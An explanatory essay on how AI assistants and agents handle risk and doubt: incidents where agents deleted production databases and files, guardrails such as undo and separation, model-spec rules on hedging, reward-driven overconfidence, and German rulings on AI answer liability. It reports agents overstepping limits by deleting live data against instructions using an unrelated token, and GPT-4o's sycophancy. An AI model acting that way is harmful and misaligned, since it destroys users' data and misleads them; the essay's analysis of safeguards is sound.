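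In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, describes how the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a login problem during a routine task in a test environment. The agent decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway, using an access token from an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's programming interface (API) did not require confirmation. The agent's written instructions prohibited guessing and running destructive version-control commands unasked.

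In the third case, Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, as Fadilpašić (2026) reported in September in *'I broke something'*. InternetUA's Ukrainian retelling, *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), explains that the developer had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The test area contained 614 Windows folders that were really pointers to the working files. When the agent cleared the test area, it followed the pointers and deleted the originals.

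| Guardrail | Replit | PocketOS | Working files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Approval prompt | Would probably have helped, because any change during a freeze was suspicious | Might have helped if it had named the live database | Unlikely to help, because the command would have looked like clearing a test folder |
| Separation from live data | Would have prevented it | Would have prevented it | Would have prevented it if the originals were outside the sandbox |
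| Undo | Worked | The API had none | The deletion also removed the history that Git, the version-control tool, needed to restore the files |

Written instructions failed all three times, which is unsurprising because nothing enforces them. Separation looks best in every column, but someone has to set it up correctly. PocketOS had a test environment, but its token also worked on the live one. Crane complained that Railway's tokens had no limits. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious.

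Crane wanted destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. This is much stronger than an Approve button, and it would cause less fatigue because it would appear only for rare and serious actions. But the owner still has to recognise that the action is wrong, and the developer in the third case might well have approved the cleanup of a test folder.

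### Making the mistake reversible

Railway already had a better safeguard on its website, where it kept the data from deleted volumes for 48 hours, but deletions through the API were immediate. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another customer had lost a database through the API and asked for help on Railway's forum. In the thread, *Postgress volume lost*, an employee answered that the deletion was permanent and quoted the documentation's warning about this. The warning was accurate and specific, but neither an agent nor a hurried developer was likely to check that page first.

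After the PocketOS deletion, Railway (2026) extended the 48-hour window to the API. The company also managed to recover PocketOS's data.

The effect of an undo function shows up clearly in the invented figures for the full disk. A bare deletion command needs 92% confidence there, because a wrong one costs 240 minutes and a right one saves 20. If the administrator can reverse the deletion in five minutes, the threshold falls to 5/(5 + 20), or 20%. More realistically, suppose one wrong deletion in ten goes unnoticed until the window has closed. The average loss is then

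0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 240 = 28.5 minutes,

and the threshold is 28.5/48.5, or 59%. The two-minute check that catches 90% of errors gives the same threshold. But the check takes two minutes every time, while the undo function takes no time when the command was right, and it also protects administrators who would have skipped the check.

An undo function fails if the action being undone can also destroy the saved copy. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports Crane's complaint that PocketOS's backups were on the same volume as the live data. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also keeps separate disaster backups, but the deletion made the customer's backups look unavailable. In the September case, the Git history was lost along with the files. Backups should therefore be stored where the agent has no permission to delete them.

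Users also need to know what an undo function covers. Replit can restore the live database to any point in the past 7 or 28 days, depending on the plan (*Data recovery*). By default, though, the ordinary rollback button restores the app and leaves the database unchanged, so a user who presses it after losing customer records gets the old code back without the records. A short warning beside the button about what it won't restore would be useful.

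Previews and trial runs let people find mistakes before a change takes effect. Railway's website collects changes into a list the user can inspect before applying any of them. Like an approval prompt, a preview works only if someone reads it, but people are more likely to read one list for a whole task than 60 separate prompts.

A trial run on a copy of the database shows what a change actually does. When a Replit user previews an earlier version of an app, the database company Neon creates a temporary branch of the database as it was at that time. The previewed app reads and writes on the branch, so a mistake there doesn't affect the live data. The September deletion shows why it is important to check that a trial copy is separate from the live database.

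Some actions, such as sending an email or publishing a password, cannot be undone, so Anthropic's auto mode never approves sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Auto mode does let the agent edit files inside a project without a check, because the user can review those edits through version control.

Undo is also awkward when the disk is full, because if Docker kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, they would still take up the space the administrator needs. The assistant could instead suggest copying the unused volumes to another machine and checking that the copies open before deleting the originals. This takes longer than a warning, but it frees the disk space and preserves the customer records.

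## How companies set the balance between caution and usefulness

When an administrator asks how to free disk space, an assistant might warn about Docker volumes, ask for the Docker version, or just give the command. Its response depends largely on choices the company that made it took months earlier about how its models should handle doubt and risk in general. Companies have several ways to put these choices into effect.

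### Who decides, and by what means

| Means | How it affects caution | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Staff describe the behaviour they want, then train and test models against the description | OpenAI's Model Spec |
| Training on ratings | The model learns to produce the kind of answer that raters prefer | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT |
| System prompt | The company or a developer places instructions before every conversation | In January 2026, OpenAI used one to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational |
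| Interface design | The product adds links, warnings or settings around the answer | ChatGPT's setting for how long a model thinks |
| Launch tests and monitoring | The company checks a new version before and just after release | In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to o4-mini within a week because more of its output triggered content flags |
| Usage data | The company sees what people choose and changes the defaults | In January 2026, OpenAI shortened thinking times because users preferred faster replies |

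Most of these examples come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Changing the system prompt is the quickest way to adjust the balance because it needs no retraining, but the same wording has to work in every conversation.

The company that trains a model also shares these decisions with others. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that, under OpenAI's rules, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. A hosting company that builds a support assistant on an OpenAI model can therefore tell it never to recommend deletion commands, and an administrator who uses the assistant can't cancel that instruction.

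### The written rules on doubt

*Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI developers in several countries now publish documents describing how their models should behave, but that there is little independent guidance on how to write one. OpenAI has changed the treatment of uncertainty in its version, the Model Spec, several times.

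The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from May 2024, listed "Express uncertainty" among its default behaviours, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. It ranked a confident right answer best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, worst, a confident wrong answer.

That order is sensible, but when a model should hedge also depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one before. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 10, 8, 0, −5 and −20 points. Hedging then scores better on average than answering confidently whenever the model is less than 88% sure of its answer. If a confident wrong answer scores −8 instead of −20, the order is the same, but hedging scores better only below 60%. A model that is 80% sure of its disk command should therefore hedge under the first scores but not the second.

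In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) said that a model can reduce the harm from its mistakes by expressing uncertainty and by giving users the information they need to decide for themselves. But Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists this instruction as a guideline, the lowest of the spec's levels of authority. Even a user's implied preference can override a guideline, so a user who had asked for short, direct answers might have unintentionally lost the hedge about Docker versions.

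OpenAI revised its Model Spec twice in the second half of 2026. In August it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and removed outdated guidance for models that don't reason before answering. In October it reorganised the whole document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

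The model still has a duty to admit doubt as part of honesty and transparency, which, in Newsroom America's summary, includes being truthful about its uncertainty. It is unclear whether the old ranking still applies. OpenAI also retired most of its detailed style guidance, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that style should now follow users' preferences more closely. It therefore matters whether a hedge counts as style or as honesty. A user could reasonably switch off "I'm not sure, but", which is mostly style, but a preference for brevity is a poor reason to leave out information such as "Older versions of Docker delete named volumes".

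Other parts of the October version apply more directly to the full-disk example. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and summed up OpenAI's position as warning people about a bad decision but letting them make it. The model may point out overlooked consequences, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what users would want on reflection as their decision. If the administrator reads the warning about named volumes and still wants the command, the model should supply it.

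In September 2025 OpenAI added a rule that agents should prefer reversible actions, and minimise and disclose irreversible ones. An agent following it would probably run `docker system prune` without `--volumes` first, then check how much space that freed. In October 2026 OpenAI moved the rule from the root level, which nobody can override, to the user level, so an explicit instruction such as "delete everything unused and don't ask" can now override it. Mowshowitz regretted the change, but also reported Claude Opus's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already permit.

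The new text keeps one related rule at the root level. A model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. So an agent that finds a volume called `test-db` can't justify deleting it by assuming that the whole server was part of an exercise.

Anthropic uses an equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution*, in training. In it, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude to be "calibrated", which means acknowledging uncertainty when relevant and conveying neither more nor less confidence than it has. They also list "needless caveats" among the familiar failures of an overcautious assistant. A third-party summary with the same title quotes Anthropic's view that the risks of being too cautious are "just as real" as those of being harmful or dishonest. The summary adds that honesty rules out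 "epistemic cowardice", or being vague to avoid trouble.

A model can meet both demands if it can tell how reliable each of its answers is. It can then mention the Docker version, which may change what the administrator does, and leave out the sentence about AI making mistakes, which won't. But a model that can't tell which of its answers are doubtful has to add caveats to all of them or to none, and the constitution treats both as failures.

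The constitution also says that when Claude works as an agent, it should look for ways to keep working, because waiting for a person can waste a lot of time. But Claude should be especially cautious before destructive actions, when a pause is most likely to be worthwhile. Anthropic also gives Claude more specific guidelines, which are often based on knowledge the model wouldn't otherwise have and must not conflict with the constitution.

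Google's nearest equivalent, its policy guidelines for the Gemini app, is much shorter. As of 2025, the stated goal was for Gemini to be as helpful as possible while avoiding output that could cause real-world harm or offence. Such output included false information that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances. That might cover a false assurance that named volumes are safe, since losing a customer database can ruin a small company. The guidelines described the output to avoid but not how Gemini should express doubt to avoid it.

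| Rules | What they imply when the administrator asks for a command | What they imply for an agent with access to the server |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2026 | Explain the risk to named volumes, then let the administrator decide | Disclose what can't be undone and prefer a reversible way, unless the user overrides this |
| Anthropic's constitution, January 2026 | State the doubt about the Docker version once and leave out general disclaimers | Keep working on the harmless steps, and pause before deleting volumes |
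| Google's guidelines for Gemini, 2025 | Avoid a false claim that could cause serious loss | No specific rule |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules lead to almost the same good answer to the disk question. A bare answer with `--volumes -f` would break both companies' rules, but current assistants can still give one because models don't always follow their companies' rules. OpenAI concedes, in a line KIberblick quotes, that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presents tests to measure the gap between the Model Spec and the models' behavior, and Anthropic has a similar evaluation of how well Claude keeps to its constitution.

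### The commercial case for always answering

A company can write a good rule about doubt and still have business reasons to release a model that doesn't follow it. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield set out these reasons in The Conversation in September 2025, in an article that Live Science reprinted as *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*. Xing was responding to a proposal by Kalai and colleagues that models should answer only when their confidence is above a stated level. Xing accepted that this would reduce hallucinations but predicted it would ruin the product.

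The full commercial argument has four premises: raters prefer confident text, training on their ratings leads the model to produce it, users leave assistants that often say "I don't know", and measuring uncertainty is expensive. The evidence is better for the first two than for the others.

In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues examined the preference data that developers use for training and found that people were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had models write answers that varied in assertiveness, asked crowd workers to mark the errors, and compared the results with more careful annotation. The crowd workers underestimated the rate of factual errors in assertive answers. Confident wording can make raters miss mistakes, so they may not be knowingly choosing confidence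 over accuracy.

Raters' bias toward confident answers should be worst for technical advice, because checking it takes specialist knowledge. If one answer says confidently that every version of Docker keeps named volumes and another adds a caveat, a rater who knows Docker well would mark down the first. A rater who doesn't can only compare how the answers read, and the first is shorter and sounds more expert.

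Training can turn a mild preference into a strong habit. A typical reward model scores answers so that the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. If raters choose the confident version of an answer 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the difference is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Training then pushes the model towards high-scoring answers, while a penalty of strength β keeps it close to its earlier behaviour. In theory, the best result under this arrangement multiplies the model's odds of choosing the confident version by

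1.5^(1/β).

Suppose the model hedged half its answers before training. If β is 1, it will hedge 40% of them afterwards. If β is 0.1, the odds of a confident answer rise by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the model will hedge only 1.7%. Real training doesn't reach this optimum, but the example shows how raters who only slightly dislike hedges could produce a model that almost never hedges. Confidence also raises the reward equally for right and wrong answers unless the raters can tell them apart.

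Some direct evidence supports this. Leng, Huang and colleagues found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) that reward models scored answers higher when they stated high confidence, regardless of their quality. Hosking and colleagues also offer preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive, although the models they compared differed in other ways too. GPT-4 became less well calibrated during reinforcement learning, which is also consistent with this.

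These studies used models that are now two or three years old, and developers can correct the bias. Leng and colleagues changed the reward to discourage unjustified confidence, which made the models better calibrated without making them less capable in general. Developers also train on signals that don't depend on anyone's taste, such as whether a program passes its tests. The second premise therefore describes what happens if a company does nothing to correct the bias, and companies have known about it for some time.

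The third premise, that users leave, has much weaker support. Xing predicted that people would quickly abandon ChatGPT if it answered "I don't know" to 30% of questions. The only direct observation in the article comes from an air-quality project in Salt Lake City, where people engaged less with displays that flagged uncertain measurements than with confident ones, even when the confident readings were wrong. That finding may not apply to assistants that people use for work, which are very different from pollution displays.

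The 30% figure is also probably too high for ordinary use. Xing based it on Kalai and colleagues' analysis of rare facts in training text, but many people ask assistants to edit a letter or explain an error message, and an assistant with a search tool can look up much of what it doesn't remember. First-person hedges made people less keen to use a system in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but that doesn't mean they would cancel a subscription.

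Product decisions show more clearly that companies believe the premise. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.3 Instant would have fewer "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", and said the update directly reflected user feedback. This partly supports the commercial argument, because users complained about caveats and the company removed some. But the list also included "overly declarative phrasing", so users also disliked an assistant that sounded too sure of itself. OpenAI reported more accurate answers in the same update, which would justify dropping some caveats anyway. Whether the change helped the administrator depends on whether a note about Docker versions counted as an unnecessary caveat.

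Xing's fourth premise is that a model which estimates its confidence has to consider several possible answers, which would greatly raise the running costs of a service that handles millions of questions a day. The version of the article in Stuff acknowledges that computing is getting cheaper, but adds that the extra work would remain.

Measuring uncertainty by comparing repeated answers is expensive, but using token probabilities or stated confidence is not. A company can save the expensive methods for risky answers. If one question in 50 calls for a command that deletes something, and the product answers only those questions twice, its computing costs rise by about 2%.

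Delay may be a bigger obstacle than cost. In January 2026, OpenAI lowered two of its thinking-time settings because it saw that users preferred faster responses, and in February it made another small cut to the standard setting. Extra thinking mainly improves answers and doesn't measure doubt, but users would be just as impatient with a second attempt or a search. OpenAI partly solved the problem by letting people choose a longer thinking time, which helps an administrator who already suspects that the question is hard.

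### How ratings misled a product team

OpenAI has documented a case in which it relied on users' short-term approval and regretted it. On 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began to withdraw the update three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI concluded that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

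OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and so did a trial in which a small share of users received the new version. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests used to approve a launch measured flattery. OpenAI released the version because of the good results, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision. It first tried to fix the problem by changing the system prompt, then withdrew the version completely.

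The GPT-4o case shows how the mechanism in the commercial argument can work at a large company with experienced staff, though it involved flattery rather than false confidence and doesn't prove that ratings made the model hedge less. Users rate an answer within seconds, when they enjoy praise and find caveats annoying. An administrator could give the Docker command a thumbs-up because it freed disk space. If they discovered the next morning that the database was missing, the rating would still be in the data as a success.

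The case also shows the limits of public complaint as a safeguard. People noticed the flattery at once because it was in the text, and they shared examples. If an update removed one useful warning in ten, users wouldn't know that anything was missing. To detect that change, a company would need to test the assistant on a set of risky requests and count how many answers mention the risk.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and user trials look good. It was still working on flattery in October 2026, when it updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to reduce "overly flattering language", according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. The update applied to free and low-cost accounts, and to the model that other subscribers get when they reach their message limits.

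### What errors cost the company

The main reply to the commercial argument is that wrong answers may also drive users away, especially confident ones, which damaged trust most in Warren and colleagues' experiment. A company that cares only about keeping customers should therefore want some hedging and abstention. The amount depends on how often users discover that an answer was wrong.

Suppose that an abstention makes a user leave with probability *a*, that a user notices a share *d* of wrong answers, and that a wrong answer they notice makes them leave with probability *w*. If the assistant is right with probability *p*, then answering loses fewer customers than abstaining when (1 − *p*) × *d* × *w* is less than *a*, or

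*p* > 1 − *a*/(*d* × *w*).

| Invented case | *a* | *w* | *d* | Company should answer above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer who notices half the errors | 0.1% | 0.5% | 50% | 60% |
| Consumer who notices every error | 0.1% | 0.5% | 100% | 80% |
| Business that tracks errors and changes supplier sooner | 0.1% | 2% | 100% | 95% |

The administrator in the disk example needed 92% confidence before a bare answer was worthwhile. In the first case, the company would gain by answering at any confidence between 60% and 92%, while the administrator would lose on average. This can happen simply because the company follows its figures for how many people return, without anyone there being careless or dishonest.

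The conflict shrinks when errors are easier to trace, and in the third case the company would be more cautious than the administrator needs. Xing similarly concedes that when AI trades, manages supply chains or diagnoses patients, a hallucination can cost far more than the computing needed to avoid it, so the economics favour caution.

Some customers pay for reliability. When OpenAI released o3-pro in June 2025, it recommended the model for hard questions "where reliability matters more than speed", even though answers could take several minutes. It charged developers ten times as much per token as for o3. It also promoted the model with a test in which a question counted as solved only if the model answered it correctly in all four attempts.

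But o3-pro's customers were paying for more right answers, which everyone wants. This is only weak evidence that they would also pay for an assistant that abstains more often. A hospital might, because its staff can check other sources and a wrong dose can harm a patient. A small company with one administrator and a full disk may prefer a model that always suggests something, but it could change its mind if a bad suggestion led to the loss of its database.

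### What design guidelines recommend

Microsoft and Google have long advised designers to show the limits of AI systems. Amershi, Weld and colleagues at Microsoft published 18 rules in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019), well before ChatGPT. One is to make clear how well the system does its tasks. Under another, "Scope services when in doubt", a system that is unsure of the user's goal should ask or do less. A third is to show users the consequences of their actions.

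In the disk case, the second of these would lead the assistant to ask which volumes matter, or to offer the command without `--volumes`. The third would have it list what each option deletes. Each of these responses gives the administrator something to act on without requiring a percentage.

Google's *People + AI Guidebook*, first published in 2019, is more doubtful about displaying confidence at all. It recommends testing whether such a display helps users decide, and warns that percentages assume a good understanding of probability. One of its alternatives is to show several of the system's best answers and let the user choose. For the full disk, the assistant could offer three commands in order of risk:

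1. `docker builder prune`, which removes leftover build files
2. `docker system prune`, which also removes stopped containers, unused networks and untagged images
3. `docker system prune -a --volumes`, which also removes all unused images and may remove stored data

The administrator can start at the top and stop when there is enough space. Ordering the commands by risk is better than adding a confidence label because it helps even if the assistant can't estimate its own reliability. It is also less of a burden on the user than an abstention. However, the assistant must still identify the riskiest command, and a user in a hurry may go straight to the third.

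Product teams don't have to follow these guidelines. The general reminders in Microsoft's own Copilot, for example, don't show how well it does a particular task. Researchers at the two companies have described good practice in some detail, so a lack of knowledge doesn't convincingly explain why some products fall short of it.

### Consumer, enterprise and specialist products

A consumer assistant has to use one set of defaults for people with very different needs. The company can't tell whether the person asking about Docker runs a hospital's servers or a hobby project, and it hears more from users who find caveats irritating than from users who avoided a mistake because of one. It therefore gives a lot of weight to speed and a pleasant tone.

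Enterprise products let customers make some of these choices. OpenAI lets administrators of business accounts control access to certain models, and companies that build on its models can write their own system prompts. Since 2024, Amazon's Bedrock, a service for building AI applications, has let customers set a minimum score for how closely an answer matches its source documents, and it blocks answers that score lower. This lets the bank or hospital that would suffer from an error decide how strict the check is. But an answer that matches documentation for the wrong version of Docker would still pass.

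Specialist products can also narrow the sources they use. In November 2026, OpenAI released healthcare configurations of its models for developers. Releasebot reports that, with web search switched on, these can search a dedicated index of medical evidence and return findings with citations. OpenAI adds that they don't replace professional judgement, a caveat that is more useful here than in a consumer app because the users often include a professional. Bloomberg's assistant, which checks every cited passage word for word, takes the same approach in finance.

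Numerical scores are also easier to use in a specialist product. An OpenAI tool that helps approved organisations find images of child sexual abuse returns scores, which trained reviewers use to decide which images to examine first. The reviewers see enough scores to learn what a high one usually means, and the scores affect only the order of their work. A consumer who sees "85%" under a single command lacks that experience and may use the number to decide whether to run the command.

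A company could build a similar specialist product for server administration. It would read the Docker version and the list of volumes before it answered, search only the documentation for that version, and refuse to delete a volume that had no recent backup. Those checks would be tiresome for someone who wanted a recipe or a birthday message. That is a good reason to leave them out of a general assistant, but it shouldn't stop a company from offering them to administrators.

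## Whether warnings and links reduce legal liability

Whether an "AI can make mistakes" warning under every answer protects a company in court depends on three legal questions: whether the answer is the company's own statement or a summary of what others have published, whether a warning changes what a reasonable user may believe, and whether the company can exclude liability by contract. German courts addressed the first two questions in 2025 and 2026, and the most detailed ruling on an AI-written search answer went against Google.

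### The Munich ruling against Google

In January 2026, someone searched Google for Verlagshaus24, a German publisher's online shop, together with the word "Betrugsmasche" (scam). Google's autocomplete suggests that word after the shop's name. The AI Overview began with "Yes". According to the overview, the shop was known for dubious business practices, lured customers into subscriptions without their knowledge, and often changed its name. The overview also included advice not to pay unjustified demands. A second search six days later produced similar accusations.

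The overviews had apparently confused the publisher with other companies. The publisher stated in an affidavit that it had no connection with them, and Google couldn't show that they were connected. The first source listed was a law firm's article that didn't mention the publisher.

The publisher and a subsidiary emailed a complaint to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. A search on 10 February still produced much the same text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. On 28 May, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, granted most of the interim injunction they wanted (case 26 O 869/26). The injunction bars Google from repeating the accusations it covers, and the court can fine Google up to €250,000 for each violation.

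The case depended on whether Google was a "direct interferer" or an "indirect interferer" under German law, a distinction that Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* A direct interferer is responsible for its own statements from the start, while an indirect interferer, such as an ordinary search engine, has to act only after somebody notifies it of an obvious violation. Google argued that it was at most an indirect interferer because the overview only summarised other people's pages.

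The court gave three reasons for treating the overview as Google's own statement:

1. **It had its own wording and structure.** The overview answered "Yes", sorted the accusations under headings and added recommendations. Google had introduced the AI and was the only party with influence over its algorithms, so it had to answer for the result.
2. **It made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages.** No page connected the publisher with the other companies or accused it of switching between their names. The court gave this reason the most weight.
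3. **The publisher would otherwise have had no adequate remedy.** It couldn't sue the owners of the linked pages, because they had never made the false claims. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, it could ignore any falsehood that took some checking to recognise.

Google also relied on older decisions in which the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, held that search engines have no general duty to check what they link to. The court reasoned that people couldn't use the internet sensibly without search engines, and that a search engine has no contact with the people who wrote the pages it finds. The Munich court accepted this reasoning for lists of links. But people can use the internet sensibly without AI Overviews, and Google can compare an overview with its sources without contacting anyone.

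The court did not decide whether the duty to make that comparison begins only after a complaint, because the publisher had already complained twice. It did rule that the duty can't be limited to obvious violations. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's commentary, suggests that this may matter more to search companies than whose statement an overview is. A company could meet such a duty with a system like Bloomberg's, which compares passages with their sources before an answer appears.

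### Why the links didn't help

Google argued that its links showed readers the overview was based on other people's pages, so Google wasn't taking responsibility for the content. It also argued that readers could use the links to check the text, and that they know they should because nobody should trust AI blindly.

The court answered the first argument by saying that the overview went beyond the linked pages. On the second, it accepted that readers might be able to check the overview and might know that they should. But a person is usually still liable for a statement even if further research could disprove it. German press law already applies this principle to front-page headlines. If a headline makes sense by itself, the publisher is liable for what it claims, even to people who read only the front page and could have turned to the article inside. Courts have applied the same rule to short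 teasers on websites and in apps.

The court added that if everyone treated AI Overviews as unreliable and had to check every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness that Google claimed for it. This is a strong point against any product whose main appeal is saving time. An assistant that saves an administrator 20 minutes does so largely because the administrator doesn't read the documentation, so a company can't easily advertise that saving and then blame the administrator for not reading the documentation.

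Google's argument is also weak because few people open the cited pages. The Munich court didn't rely on this, and its reasoning would apply even if half of all readers checked, because the other half would still believe the accusation.

### Whether a visible warning would have changed the result

The Munich court noted that the overview contained no hint that its content might be unreliable, so readers had no reason to check it. The overview was labeled "Übersicht mit KI" (AI Overview), and a menu beside it opened a box with information about the source, but the court evidently didn't consider either a sufficient warning.

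Google could therefore argue that a clear warning above the text would have made a difference, but it probably would have helped only a little. A warning would have given readers a reason to check, but the overview would still have used its own wording and made claims that no source contained. The publisher would still have had nobody else to sue. The remark about usefulness suggests that the court would have been impatient with a company that offered answers and told everyone not to rely on them.

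Hedging the doubtful claim itself might reduce liability more than a standing disclaimer. German courts interpret a statement as a reasonable audience would understand it in context. According to a 2025 Federal Constitutional Court decision quoted in the judgment, a conclusion that the average reader can recognise as conjecture generally counts as an opinion, not a factual claim. German law protects opinions more strongly, whereas people don't usually have to tolerate false factual claims about them.

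The answer "This shop may be connected with a company that has been accused of fraud, but no source confirms it" could have a different legal status from "Yes". A general warning such as "AI can make mistakes" is much less likely to change an answer's legal status, because readers can't tell from it which claim is a guess.

But even an opinion can be unlawful. The Munich court classed the central accusation of dubious practices as an opinion, and one of the overviews described the scam as "alleged" in a heading. Google still lost on that accusation because it rested on the false connection with the other companies. The court also gave Google's interest in free expression less weight than usual, since the opinion came from an algorithm and didn't express anyone's conviction. A hedge is therefore most likely to help if it covers the specific fact that turns out to be false.

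The ruling is not final. Google announced in June 2026 that it would appeal (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*), and there appears to be no decision on an appeal yet. The court also made its findings in interim proceedings, where the parties need only show that their version of the facts is credible.

### The Berlin ruling, where links did help

Four days after the Munich decision, a regional court in Berlin took almost the opposite view of the same product (LG Berlin II, 2026). A perfume company claimed that Google was using its trademarks without permission in AI texts that named cheaper imitations of its brands and linked to their sellers. The texts appeared in AI Overviews and in Google's AI Mode, where users can ask follow-up questions.

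The Berlin court rejected the claim. It held that a reasonably attentive user would recognise an AI Overview as a new format for search results, in which the AI summarises what other websites contain. The many links in the text, the short extracts, the preview images and the overview's position directly above the ordinary results made this clear. Google therefore didn't need to distance itself from the content with a disclaimer. The court thought users would understand that the AI was summarising other websites even if it didn't explicitly refer to its sources.

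The two courts differed largely because they were answering different legal questions. A company uses a trademark in the relevant sense only if the mark appears in its own commercial communication. Few people would conclude from a list of imitation perfumes that Google sells perfume or promotes it on its own behalf. The Munich court had to decide who had accused the publisher of fraud, and the central accusation appeared only in the overview.

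SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), another law firm's commentary, argues that the decisions are compatible for a further reason. The perfume texts largely kept to the search results, while the overview about the publisher added invented connections and told readers what to do. On this reading, a provider is more likely to be liable the further an answer goes beyond its sources and the more it looks like an independent judgement.

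This explains the two outcomes well, but part of the conflict remains. The Munich court held Google responsible because only Google can influence the algorithms. The Berlin court found that Google doesn't steer the content, which depends on what third parties have published and which patterns the AI recognises. These descriptions can't both be a sound basis for deciding who controls an AI Overview.

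Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach, warning that providers might restrict their products too much if they had to answer for every generated text as their own. That risk is real for an assistant, which could end up refusing more questions. But the judges in the Munich case found that nobody else had made the false statement, and the Berlin approach would have left the publisher with that problem.

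If SKW Schwarz is right, it matters legally as well as practically whether the cited pages support an assistant's claims. A company would find it hardest to argue that it was only summarising when those pages don't support the claim.

An answer to the disk question could contain both kinds of claim. "With `--volumes`, the command also removes anonymous volumes" closely follows Docker's documentation, and a link to that page would help show that the information is Docker's. "It is safe to run on your database server" is the assistant's own judgement, and a link to Docker's introduction to volumes wouldn't make Docker responsible for it.

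### When a company's own chatbot gets it wrong

A company that runs a chatbot on its own website has an even weaker argument that the answers are somebody else's. The leading German example is a case against Aesthetify, a provider of cosmetic treatments whose two managing directors are doctors known as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". In April 2025, the company's chatbot told a visitor that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, although neither had completed any specialist training. In two other answers, the chatbot gave them specialist titles that don't exist, and each time it offered to book an appointment.

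Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that sued, has published the Higher Regional Court of Hamm's judgment of 12 May 2026 (case 4 UKl 3/25). Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that an outside firm had built it, and that nobody could tell why it had produced the false answers. It also said that the chatbot had drawn only on the company's own texts, which didn't contain the error.

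The court held that the chatbot's answers were the company's own conduct. It compared the chatbot to software that assembles contracts from a customer's answers, which the Federal Court of Justice had already treated as the provider's own business activity. No human decides on each document that software produces either, but the company decides to use the software and sets its limits.

Like Google, Aesthetify argued that users know AI makes mistakes and check its answers. It added that potential patients would look at the doctors' profiles on its website, which were accurate. The court found no evidence that people are generally so cautious. It thought that many consumers place particular trust in computer-generated answers because they regard machines as less prone to error than people. The court added that the company would hardly have chosen to communicate with customers through the chatbot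 if they distrusted it.

This rejects the "everybody knows" argument more directly than the Munich decision did. But the court presented its view of consumers' trust as general knowledge and cited no studies. The experiments described earlier only partly support that view, because people's trust varied with the wording and the task. In a future case, a company could present evidence about its own users, such as data showing that most open the linked page before they book. It would have to collect that data first, and the results might not help its case.

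Accurate information elsewhere on the website didn't protect Aesthetify from liability. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the ruling as consistent with a 2024 Canadian decision about another company's chatbot. It presents the two cases as early signs that judges will apply the same standards to a chatbot's statements as to the fixed text on a website.

The Hamm decision isn't final either. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) still listed the case as open in June 2026. A decision by the Federal Court of Justice would carry far more weight than any ruling so far.

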